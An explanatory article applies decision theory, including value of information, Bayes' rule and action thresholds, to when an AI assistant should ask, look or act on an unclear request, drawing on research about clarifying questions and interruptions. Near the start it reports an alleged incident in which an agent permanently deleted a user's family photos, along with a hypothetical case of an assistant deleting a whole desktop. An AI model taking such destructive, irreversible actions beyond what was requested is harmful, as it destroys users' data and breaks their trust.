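# When an AI assistant should ask, try or act to learn what its user wants

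## The choice an assistant faces when a request is unclear

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is a program built around a language model that acts on a person's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an assistant has tools that let it edit files, run commands, send messages and book tickets. The user types a request in ordinary language and the assistant works out the steps. Many requests have two or more sensible readings that call for different steps. Someone who types "clean up my project folder" may mean only the temporary files that programs leave behind, or may also mean the old drafts. Deleting drafts the user wanted to keep would do real damage, but an assistant that stopped to ask about every file would be of little use.

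OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives almost the same case as an example of a misunderstood task, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Something similar may have happened to the venture capitalist Nick Davidov. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, he asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and he alleges that it deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the deletion bypassed the Trash and standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped to restore the files through iCloud. Davidov had specified what to delete, so this looks more like a mistake in carrying out the request than a misunderstanding of it.

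### Why requests leave things out

Users often leave details out of a request because they never thought to include them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the preferred departure time and how the traveller feels about layovers. Even a more capable model would need an answer from the traveller, or at least a record of past trips, because these details are specific to the traveller.

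Other omissions come from not knowing what to say. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They picked out the conversations in which a researcher reworded the query after seeing an answer, then compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of the 203 pairs, the last version added something. Of those 176, 45% added scope, such as a time period or a population, 37% added a technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer, such as its format or the comparisons it should make. Some added more than one of these.

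The sample is small, with only three people, and includes only queries that someone rewrote, so 176 in 203 is not an estimate of how often requests in general fall short. The kinds of gap are more informative than the count. The order of events is also more informative, because these users supplied the missing information after reading an answer written without it.

Users also have standards so ordinary that they don't state them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, calls these "background desiderata". A programmer who asks for a bug fix expects it in the language the program already uses, and might not mention this even if asked about their goals. Asking questions is therefore a poor way to learn such standards, and the assistant mostly has to infer them from what people in that position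 usually want.

An assistant can also infer too much. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten.

### What the assistant can do about it

Given the folder request, an assistant has five options, and it can use several in turn.

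- Act on its best guess. It settles on a reading and carries it out, preferably telling the user what it assumed.
- Ask. It sends the user a message, waits, and acts on the reply.
- Look in records it may read, such as the folder's history or the user's earlier messages, for signs of what the user wants.
- Try something and watch. It does part of the job, or does it in a form that is easy to take back, and lets the user's reaction guide the rest.
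- Do nothing, and leave the folder as it is.

Research tends to cover only part of this list. Dong and colleagues reduce the choice to "clarify or commit", where at each turn the assistant either asks another question or ends the dialogue with a final action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models it as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share one goal that only the person knows. The user can correct the assistant after it has acted, so the assistant can also learn by acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that measures whether agents hold back when they should. Its tasks include requests with a missing or ambiguous detail, paired with versions on which the agent should go ahead, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything.

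An assistant can also act on a guess without noticing that it is guessing. Wen and colleagues sorted agents' responses to incomplete queries into Ask, Assume (the agent states an assumption and proceeds) and Unaware (it answers as if the query were complete). An unaware agent acts on the only reading it found, without weighing other options. A rule for choosing between readings can't help it until it notices a second one.

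Anthropic separates gaps that an agent can fill by its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In its example, an assistant is filing the receipts from a business trip when a hotel charge is flagged for exceeding the nightly cap. The assistant can look up the cap in the company's expense policy, but probably no document says whether the employee would rather contest the rejection or pay the difference. Similarly, file dates in the project folder will show which drafts are old, but not whether the user still wants them.

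### Questions, permission requests and trial actions

A clarifying question and a permission request look alike because both are messages that wait for a reply. An assistant asks a clarifying question to learn the user's intent before acting. For example, a travel assistant might ask whether a layover is acceptable if it saves money, because the answer will help it pick a flight. An assistant makes a permission request when it has already chosen an action and needs the user to allow it. In an everyday example from Anthropic, a user can let Claude read their calendar at any time but require approval before it sends someone an invitation. Claude already has the invitation ready when it asks for that approval.

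A trial action is one that the assistant takes partly to learn the user's intent from their reaction. For example, an email assistant told to keep newsletters out of the way might move one week's worth into a separate folder and see whether the user drags any back. The assistant learns something without asking a question, but it changes the user's mailbox in the process.

Both kinds of message are common in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. In the largest group, 35%, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This is effectively a clarifying question, because the choice reveals a preference, although the agent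 has already done much of the planning. Other reasons for stopping include needing test results, passwords or access from the user, which have little to do with the user's intent.

A "yes" to a permission request is weak evidence about what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests from AI agents. One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they expected. The researchers recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, attributes 31 of them in part to approval prompts that showed the user a command but not its effects on the files. A prompt to run a setup script looks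 routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so the approval reveals almost nothing about what the user intended.

One message can also both seek approval and invite the user to say more about what they had in mind. In another example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's recommended reply proposes to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether the user wants anything handled differently.

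### Every option acts on the world

Asking and looking both have drawbacks, so an assistant can't simply gather information until it is sure before doing anything with consequences. A question takes the user's attention, and the user may be asleep or busy when it arrives. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a cost function that includes both the effort of reading a question and writing an answer and the harm of receiving a wrong action.

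When an assistant searches, it reads private material, and many people object to that even though reading doesn't change any files. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access than other kinds of permission. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out access to email or other personal information.

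These drawbacks are side effects, the field's term for changes to the user or the world that the user did not request. OpenAI's examples include purchases, sent emails and deleted files, but also web requests that carry sensitive user data and even generating text, which may use up the user's time and money. Doing nothing also has consequences, such as the disk staying full or the deadline passing. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

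### Intent, belief and utility

If every option has effects, the assistant needs a common scale to compare them. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides such a scale using only a few terms.

The *intent*, θ (theta), is what the user wants from this request, which the assistant knows only in part. The *belief*, b, is the set of probabilities the assistant gives to the possible intents, so b(θ) is the probability of intent θ, and the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers have to extract these probabilities from a language model. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to write out its probabilities for a given set of possibilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model propose several intents in plain language and score how well each fits the conversation so far.

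*Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising a belief when evidence e arrives. Multiply the old probability of each intent by the probability of seeing that evidence if the intent were the true one, then divide by the total so that the results again add up to 1:

new b(θ) = b(θ) × P(e | θ) ÷ (the sum of b(θ′) × P(e | θ′) over all intents θ′)

In the folder example, let intent A be "temporary files only" and intent B be "temporary files and also the old drafts". Suppose the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, based on what people generally want from a clean-up. The message doesn't mention drafts. Suppose 80% of people with intent A would write such a message (the others would add a warning to leave the drafts alone), compared with 30% of people with intent B. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for B, which sum to 0.60. Dividing each by 0.60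 gives updated probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

So the user's silence about the drafts has raised the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.8, but only because we assumed that the two groups of people write differently. If people who want their drafts gone were also 80% likely not to mention them, the probabilities would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. An assistant with a poor model of how its users phrase things can therefore apply the rule correctly and still be confidently wrong.

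*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, given the user's intent. For an action a it is U(θ, a), and the same action can have a high utility under one intent and a terrible one under another. Since the assistant does not know which intent is the true one, it works with the *expected utility*, the average of these numbers weighted by the belief:

EU(a) = the sum of b(θ) × U(θ, a) over all intents θ

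### The folder in numbers

The assistant could do either of two clean-ups right away. The narrow one removes the temporary files. The wide one also removes the old drafts, and its deletions are permanent. Zero on the scale means the folder is left unchanged.

Under intent A, the narrow clean-up is exactly what the user wanted and has a utility of 10. Under intent B, it does only part of the job and has a utility of 4. The wide clean-up has a utility of 10 under B but −40 under A, because it destroys work the user meant to keep. The assistant can also ask first, which lowers utility by 1 and gets a true answer. Asking is worthwhile if the value of information, the expected gain in utility from choosing after the answer instead of before it, is greater than 1.

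| Action | Intent A: temporary files only (probability 0.8) | Intent B: also the old drafts (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow clean-up | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Wide clean-up, deleting for good | −40 | 10 | −30 |

In the last column, the formula gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 for the narrow clean-up and 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 10 = −30 for the wide one. An assistant that had to act at once, without asking, should therefore remove the temporary files and leave the drafts alone.

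## What an answer is worth

In the folder example, asking lowers utility by 1, and the assistant can expect a utility of at most 8.8 without asking. To decide whether to ask, it needs to compare the value of the answer with that loss. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed a measure of this value in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), for problems such as whether to pay for a sample before making a business decision. Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Current work on AI assistants still uses their definition.

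### The formula

Write V(b) for the value of acting now, with belief b:

V(b) = the largest EU(a) over all available actions a

Suppose the assistant asks a question q first. Each possible answer y has some probability P(y), and Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief, b_y. The assistant then takes the best action for that new belief, which is worth V(b_y). It doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over them:

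value after the answer = the sum of P(y) × V(b_y) over all answers y

The value of information is the difference:

VoI(q) = value after the answer − V(b)

The assistant should ask only if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking.

For the folder, V(b) is 8.8, the expected value of the narrow clean-up. Suppose the assistant asks "Should I delete the old drafts too?" and the user answers truthfully. The answer is no with probability 0.8, in which case the narrow clean-up has a value of 10, and yes with probability 0.2, in which case the wide clean-up has a value of 10. The value after the answer is therefore 10, and the question is worth 10 − 8.8 = 1.2. Asking subtracts 1, which leaves the user better off by 0.2. If asking subtracted 1.5, the assistant should remove the temporary files without asking.

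All of the 1.2 comes from the "yes", which makes the assistant switch and gains 6 (10 instead of 4), so the value is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A "no" adds nothing because the assistant then does the clean-up it would have done anyway. No answer about the user's intent can be worth more than a perfect one, so if even a perfect answer would be worth less than the burden of getting it, the assistant can stop calculating and act.

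The value of an answer can be computed exactly only if the problem is fully specified. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) fully specifies the problems in its benchmark by posing each decision as an optimisation problem, so that a solver can compute how much each missing fact could change the best decision. An assistant working with a real user has to estimate the value. Dong and colleagues restrict the assistant to questions with a fixed list of answers. A language model predicts how likely each answer would be under each intent. For each answer, it then states how probable each intent would be if the user had given that answer.

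### High stakes and safe options

The possibility of a terrible mistake is not always a reason to ask. Suppose the drafts are irreplaceable, and deleting them against the user's wishes has a utility of −4,000 instead of −40. The narrow clean-up still has an expected utility of 8.8, and a true answer would raise that to 10, so the question is still worth 1.2. The larger loss doesn't change this value because the assistant would not have deleted the drafts without asking.

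If the assistant doesn't ask and takes the safe option, the narrow clean-up, the user loses 6 units when they wanted the drafts gone as well. If that loss were only 1 unit, the question would be worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and asking would waste the user's time however valuable the drafts were.

The size of the possible damage does affect what a question is worth when the assistant would otherwise take the risky action. Suppose earlier messages have convinced it that the user wants the drafts gone with a probability of 0.95. The wide clean-up is then the best immediate action, with an expected utility of 7.5, and the question is worth 2.5 because it removes a 5% risk of destroying wanted work. If that mistake had a utility of −90, the question would be worth 5. The question's value can't rise above 5.7, because if the mistake were bad enough, the assistant would choose the narrow clean-up even without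 asking.

Stakes also matter when there is no decent fallback. Dong and colleagues had agents play two guessing games with the same penalty of 0.05 per question. In one they identified an animal for a reward of 1, and in the other they diagnosed a patient for a reward of 10. A wrong guess earned nothing in either game. With ten times the reward, a given answer is worth ten times as much, but the penalty for asking stays the same. So in the medical game, their agent kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

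### Why free information does not hurt

Under certain conditions, an answer can't make the user worse off on average, leaving aside the burden of asking. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967, though he was not the first. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner from 1931.

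The assistant could always ignore the answer. Suppose it plans to ask and then do the narrow clean-up whatever the user replies. This plan is worth 10 after a "no" and 4 after a "yes", so its average value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, the same as doing the narrow clean-up now. An assistant that picks the best action after each answer will do at least as well.

Skyrms presents the proof as a change in the order of two operations. Let g(y, a) be the probability of answer y times the expected utility of action a given that answer. Then:

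deciding now = the largest, over actions a, of (the sum of g(y, a) over answers y)

deciding after the answer = the sum, over answers y, of (the largest g(y, a) over actions a)

A sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. The two are equal only if a single action is best after every possible answer.

The same result can be shown geometrically. Let p be the probability of intent B, that the user also wants the old drafts gone. The expected utility of the narrow clean-up is 10 − 6p and that of the wide one is −40 + 50p, both straight lines. V(b) is the higher of the two lines at each p. It falls from 10 at p = 0 to about 4.6 at about p = 0.89, where the lines cross, then rises to 10 at p = 1.

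A curve made from the highest of several straight lines is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. An answer moves the belief to one of several new points, and under Bayes' rule those points average out to the old belief. Because V is convex, its average over the new points is at least its value at the old one, by Jensen's inequality. A perfect answer moves p to 0 or 1, where V is 10, so its value is 10 minus V at the current p.

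That gap is 1.2 at p = 0.2 and 3 at p = 0.5, where the assistant is most uncertain about the intent. It is widest, at about 5.4, when p = 0.89. At that point the assistant is fairly sure what the user wants, but it can't tell which clean-up to do.

### How the conditions fail for a real assistant

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth explains that "free" information, in Good's proof, must change only the agent's beliefs. The same actions must be available before and after the answer, and each outcome must keep its utility. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and, Skyrms adds, that it will then choose the best action. Any of these conditions can fail when an assistant is at work.

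The available actions can change while the assistant waits for an answer. A cheap fare may sell out, or a deadline may pass. For an agent in the middle of a long task, an answer about a step it has already completed may come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) therefore concludes from the theory that the value of a question should depend on when it is asked.

Asking can also add options that benefit the user. Asked about the drafts, the user might reply "put them in the archive", which the assistant hadn't considered. A permission request can make an action available without teaching the assistant anything about intent. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, separates a ledger of permissions from the assistant's belief about what the user wants. Only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal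 alters the ledger. On this view, a permission request can be worth making even if its value of information is zero.

Gathering information can also change the outcomes. In Skyrms's example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott later asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says he is, because he lit it to check. An assistant makes the same mistake if it runs a clean-up script to find out which files the script deletes. Even asking the user a question can do some damage, for instance if it names a confidential file while the user is sharing their screen.

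Asking can also lower expected utility if the assistant trusts its reading of the answer too much. Suppose asking about the drafts does not itself reduce utility and the user answers honestly, but the assistant misreads 3% of replies, taking a "no" for a "yes" or the reverse, and acts on its reading with full confidence. The expected utility after asking is then about 8.76, slightly less than the 8.8 it would get by not asking, because the rare wrong deletion does so much harm. If the assistant knew its error rate, it would do better. On reading a "yes", it would put the probability of intent B at 0.890, just below the 0.893 at which deleting the drafts becomes worthwhile, so it would keep them.

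There is good evidence that language models depart from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian agent's new beliefs must average out to its old one, because if it expected its belief to shift in some direction, it should have shifted already. The convexity argument relies on this, which is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested it by having models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate model scored the strength of the belief at the beginning and end of the reasoning. The starting belief would not predict the change in a Bayesian reasoner, but it did in most of the models and settings, because models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On the questions with known answers, this tendency was associated with lower accuracy.

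That differs considerably from reading a user's reply, since the models were mostly reasoning on their own about the outside world. But He and colleagues also cite a much closer case from Qiu and others, in which language models failed to update their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds in the way that Bayes' rule requires.

It is less clear whether newer models do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that consistency declined over long interactions. In repeated games, the internal beliefs of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later. If assistants share this flaw, the tenth answer in a long exchange will be worth less to them than the formula implies. *From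 Drift to Coherence* (2026) is an attempt to make models' beliefs more stable. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones tested, so these results are better evidence that the problem exists than of its current size.

Neth goes further, arguing that even an agent that always updates correctly may be right to refuse free information if it gives some probability to updating badly. In his example, a charming stranger at a racetrack offers an opinion on the horses, and a bettor who might be swayed too easily could do better by betting before hearing it. Neth also mentions an exception that Good himself described in 1974. The theorem does not hold when one person decides whether someone else should learn more. A user who decides what an assistant may read is in this position, and can reasonably withhold a file that they would have wanted to consult themselves.

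The proof also assumes that the agent has a single probability for each intent. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4", under the plausible decision rules for such agents. A language model that gives a different probability each time someone rewords the prompt arguably has imprecise beliefs.

I'd be wrong to call any of this a reason never to ask.

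At p = 0.5, the same question would still be worth about 2.2 with the same 3% of replies misread. But when the margin is thin, as at p = 0.2, small errors in reading the reply or updating on it are enough to reverse the decision.

### Information gain is a different quantity

Many methods choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the intent. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

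H(b) = −(the sum of b(θ) × log₂ b(θ) over all intents θ)

Entropy is 0 when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when two intents are equally likely. For the folder, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.72 bits.

Suppose the assistant asks "Are you short of disk space?", and that 90% of people who want their drafts deleted would say yes, compared with 10% of those who want to keep them. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" raises the probability of intent B from 0.2 to 0.69, and a "no" lowers it to 0.03. On average, the answer removes 0.36 bits, half of the assistant's uncertainty. But deleting the drafts is the better choice only if the probability of intent B is above 0.89, so the assistant will do the narrow clean-up after either answer. The question is therefore worth nothing if the assistant has to act straight afterwards.

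It can still help the assistant decide whether a second question is worthwhile. After a "yes", asking directly about the drafts would be worth 4.2, well above the 1 unit of utility lost by asking. After a "no", it would be worth only 0.2. If the assistant can check the free disk space itself with almost no loss of utility, its best plan is to check, ask about the drafts only if space is short, and otherwise go ahead. A calculation limited to one step ahead would not find this plan, which has an expected utility of 9.6, compared with 9 for asking about the drafts straight away.

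The two measures can also rank situations in opposite order. When the probability of intent B is 0.95, a perfect answer removes 0.29 bits of uncertainty but is worth 2.5, because it may prevent a disastrous deletion. When the probability is 0.2, it removes 0.72 bits and is worth 1.2.

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) make the same objection to information gain in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, which is about systems that recommend products. They argue that often only a small part of what a system could learn about a person affects what it should recommend, but concede that information gain is often easier to compute. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, with the logarithm of the probability given to the true intent in place of the user's utility. Information gain would be the right measure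 for an assistant whose only job was to guess what the user wanted.

For agents whose calls to other software fail when a detail is missing, learning the detail and being able to act well are almost the same thing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) studies such agents and scores a question by how far the answer shifts the model's probability towards the user's true goal. The two differed more when the task was answering ambiguous questions. With a small Llama model, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method reached its best score after 5.6 questions on average, while a version that used information gain asked up to 9 and scored slightly lower.

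### Thresholds for acting and asking

These sums often reduce to a few cut-off probabilities, so an assistant doesn't always need to work through them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives such cut-offs for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Its text classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct.

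Take the choice between acting and not acting first. It has four possible outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the service or doesn't. Let p be the probability that the user wants it, and u the utility of each outcome:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(don't act) = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

Call the gain from acting when the user wants it G = u(act, wanted) − u(don't act, wanted), and the harm from acting when they don't H = u(don't act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

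p* = H ÷ (H + G)

The program should act above p* and not below it. In the folder example, acting means the wide clean-up and not acting means the narrow one. The harm is 10 − (−40) = 50 and the gain is 10 − 4 = 6, so p* = 50 ÷ 56 = 0.89, the point where the two lines crossed.

Horvitz points out that the threshold p* rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the program fails to help.

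Horvitz then adds dialogue as a third option, with one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't. Asking is usually worse than acting straight away if the user wants the service, but better if they don't. That creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

In the folder example, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 whichever clean-up the user wants. It beats the narrow clean-up when 9 > 10 − 6p, which means p is above 1/6, and it beats the wide clean-up when 9 > −40 + 50p, which means p is below 0.98.

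| Probability that the user also wants the drafts gone | Narrow clean-up | Ask first | Wide clean-up | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.4 | 9 | −35 | Narrow |
| 0.20 | 8.8 | 9 | −30 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 7 | 9 | −15 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 4.6 | 9 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 4.06 | 9 | 9.5 | Wide |

The range in which asking is best shrinks as questions get more expensive, and disappears once a question costs more than about 5.4.

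LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds. When the program couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it still acted, but less precisely, by showing the relevant week. Horvitz describes the design but gives no measure of how often LookOut made the right choice. Its mistakes did little harm because users could correct or discard a draft appointment, unlike a deleted file.

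### Why one confidence level does not fit every decision

A simpler rule, asking until the assistant's confidence in its best guess passes a fixed level such as 90%, fails in the folder example because the two actions need different levels. The assistant should go ahead with the narrow clean-up once it is 83% sure that the user wants only that, but should not delete the drafts until it is 98% sure that the user wants them gone. Under the 90% rule, an assistant that was 88% sure of the narrow reading would ask a question worth 0.72, which is less than the burden of asking, 1. An assistant that was 95% sure of the wide reading would delete the drafts without asking, although the question would have been worth 2.5. Lowering the level would make it more likely that the assistant deletes the drafts without asking when it should ask, and raising it would lead to more needless questions.

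The right level also depends on the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues varied this penalty in their guessing games. For each penalty, they tried nine settings for several simpler rules and picked the best-scoring rule. The table compares its score with that of their value-of-information method, which needed no tuning.

| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Value of information |
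|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best simpler rule changed three times as the cost of a question rose, so a level tuned for low costs would have done badly at high ones. The value-of-information method won at the three lower costs, even though the simpler rules had the benefit of hindsight, but lost at the two higher ones. At a cost of 0.20, it could have scored about 0 by never asking, so its questions lowered its score overall. With accurate probabilities that should not happen on average, because the method asks only when it expects a net gain. The most likely explanation is that it overestimated what the answers would be worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models'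 stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnosis, the game with ten times the reward.

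## What a question costs the user, and when to ask it

In the folder example, asking a question lowered utility by 1 unit, a number chosen for convenience. A real question has several drawbacks. The user has to read and answer it, and may have to leave other work to do so and then find their place again. The assistant may sit idle until they reply. A pointless question can lower their opinion of the assistant, and a long run of questions can make them answer the later ones carelessly.

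An assistant that asks only when the answer is worth more than the burden of the question must therefore re-estimate that burden from moment to moment. The time needed to read a question stays about the same, but the burden of switching tasks and waiting depends on when the question arrives, and the harm from carelessness depends on how many questions came before.

### Reading and answering

Answering a simple question takes a few seconds. In *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed 53 people a product description, then hid it and had them find the product in an online catalogue by answering questions such as whether "rosewood" was relevant to the product. They could answer yes, no or not sure, and stop at any time. The median answer took 5 seconds. People answered 11.4 questions per product on average, with a median of 7. Most (77%) stopped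 because they had found the product, while 14% stopped because they were tired of answering.

So people will put up with a fair number of short questions, at least when they are paid and have nothing else to do. But 17.3% of their answers contradicted the product's description, and another 9.6% were "not sure". The system updated on the correct answer every time anyway, which a real assistant can't do. If 17% of users gave the wrong answer about their old drafts, a "yes" would raise the probability that they wanted the drafts gone from 0.2 to only 0.54. Deleting them makes sense only above 0.89, so asking wouldn't change what the assistant should do.

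That is probably too pessimistic for the folder, because people know what they want done with their own files better than they remember a product description. Wording also seems to matter, since people answered a few of the questions wrong almost every time. People who took longer to answer made fewer mistakes.

### Switching attention

Counting only the five seconds a user spends reading a question leaves out its effect on whatever else they were doing. Researchers in human-computer interaction were measuring this effect long before today's AI assistants existed. In 2004, Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* tested whether some moments are better than others for interrupting someone. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They expected an interruption to be less disruptive at a boundary that many viewers agreed on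 than in the middle of a step.

Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for academic publications. In most trials, a full-screen window interrupted them and they had to choose a headline for a news story. The window appeared at a moment predicted to be good for interrupting (such as just after they had finished a correction), at one predicted to be bad (while they were typing) or at random. The remaining trials had no interruptions.

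Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49% higher. Students also rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment. Timing did not significantly affect how long the tasks took. The good moments were not reliably better than random ones, except on time pressure, though 16 people is a small group for detecting such a difference. The experiment is better evidence against interrupting someone in the middle of a step than for any particular way of predicting the ideal moment. Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that interrupting at a boundary between tasks is better because the mental resources used for the last task are free and the next task does not yet need them.

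In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) studied whether the subject of an interruption matters. Their 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering a backlog of 12 emails in each condition. In two of the three conditions, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. The supervisor's questions were about either human resources, such as how many employees were in that day, or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

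| Condition | Minutes on the emails, without the interruptions | Stress (1–20) | Frustration (1–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Related questions | 20.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Unrelated questions | 20.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

People worked faster when they were repeatedly interrupted, and made no more errors. But they wrote somewhat shorter emails, felt more stress and frustration, and had to put in more effort. Related questions were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a question causes little stress because it is on topic. However, the supervisor's related questions didn't help anyone finish the email they were writing, whereas a good clarifying question does help with the user's task.

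Interruptions may not always make people work faster. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that they lengthened task times and had no effect on stress.

In all these experiments the interrupted person was doing the work, whereas someone who has handed a job to an assistant is free to do something else. Just after sending the request, they are still thinking about it and may not have started anything else, so answering a question involves hardly any switching. Twenty minutes later, the same question interrupts another task. They may have only just started that task, which is a bad time to interrupt them. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people interrupted early in a search were more likely to forget what they were looking for than people interrupted late.

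### Waiting for the reply

A question that takes five seconds to answer can hold up a job all night if the user has gone to bed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away when Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command.

While an assistant waits for an answer, it can often keep working on whatever the answer can't affect. In the folder example, the user wants the temporary files gone whichever clean-up they meant, so the assistant can ask about the drafts and delete the temporary files while it waits. If the user never replies, the narrow clean-up is still done. The wait is a serious drawback only when all the other work depends on the answer, and then the answer is likely to be valuable too.

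### When a poor question is worse than none

Users also judge the assistant by what it asks. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, tested this in web search with 89 people and four search tasks. Some participants saw ordinary search results, while others also saw a panel above them with a question and a few answers to click. The researchers wrote the questions by hand and graded them as low, middle or high quality. For someone planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a high-quality question was which Bellevue they meant, with a list to choose from, and a low-quality one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

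| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Rated helpful | Correct results found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.7 |
| Low quality only | 3.00 | 22% | 1.9 |
| Middle quality only | 3.63 | 50% | 1.7 |
| High quality only | 3.65 | 72% | 2.0 |
| One at every search, at least one of high quality | 3.32 | 62% | 1.4 |

Good questions helped on every measure. Poor ones lowered satisfaction but didn't slow people down, probably because most people ignored them. The last row is the most useful for designing an assistant. Showing a question at every search, whatever its quality, cancelled the gain in satisfaction from good questions and made people slower than they were with no questions.

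A poor first question also had a lasting effect. People saved 0.32 correct results per search when a good question followed a poor one, compared with 0.65 when it followed another good one. Their satisfaction was 3.04 in the first case and 3.33 in the second. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, whose ratings typically differed from the average by more than a point, so the order of the scores is more reliable than their size.

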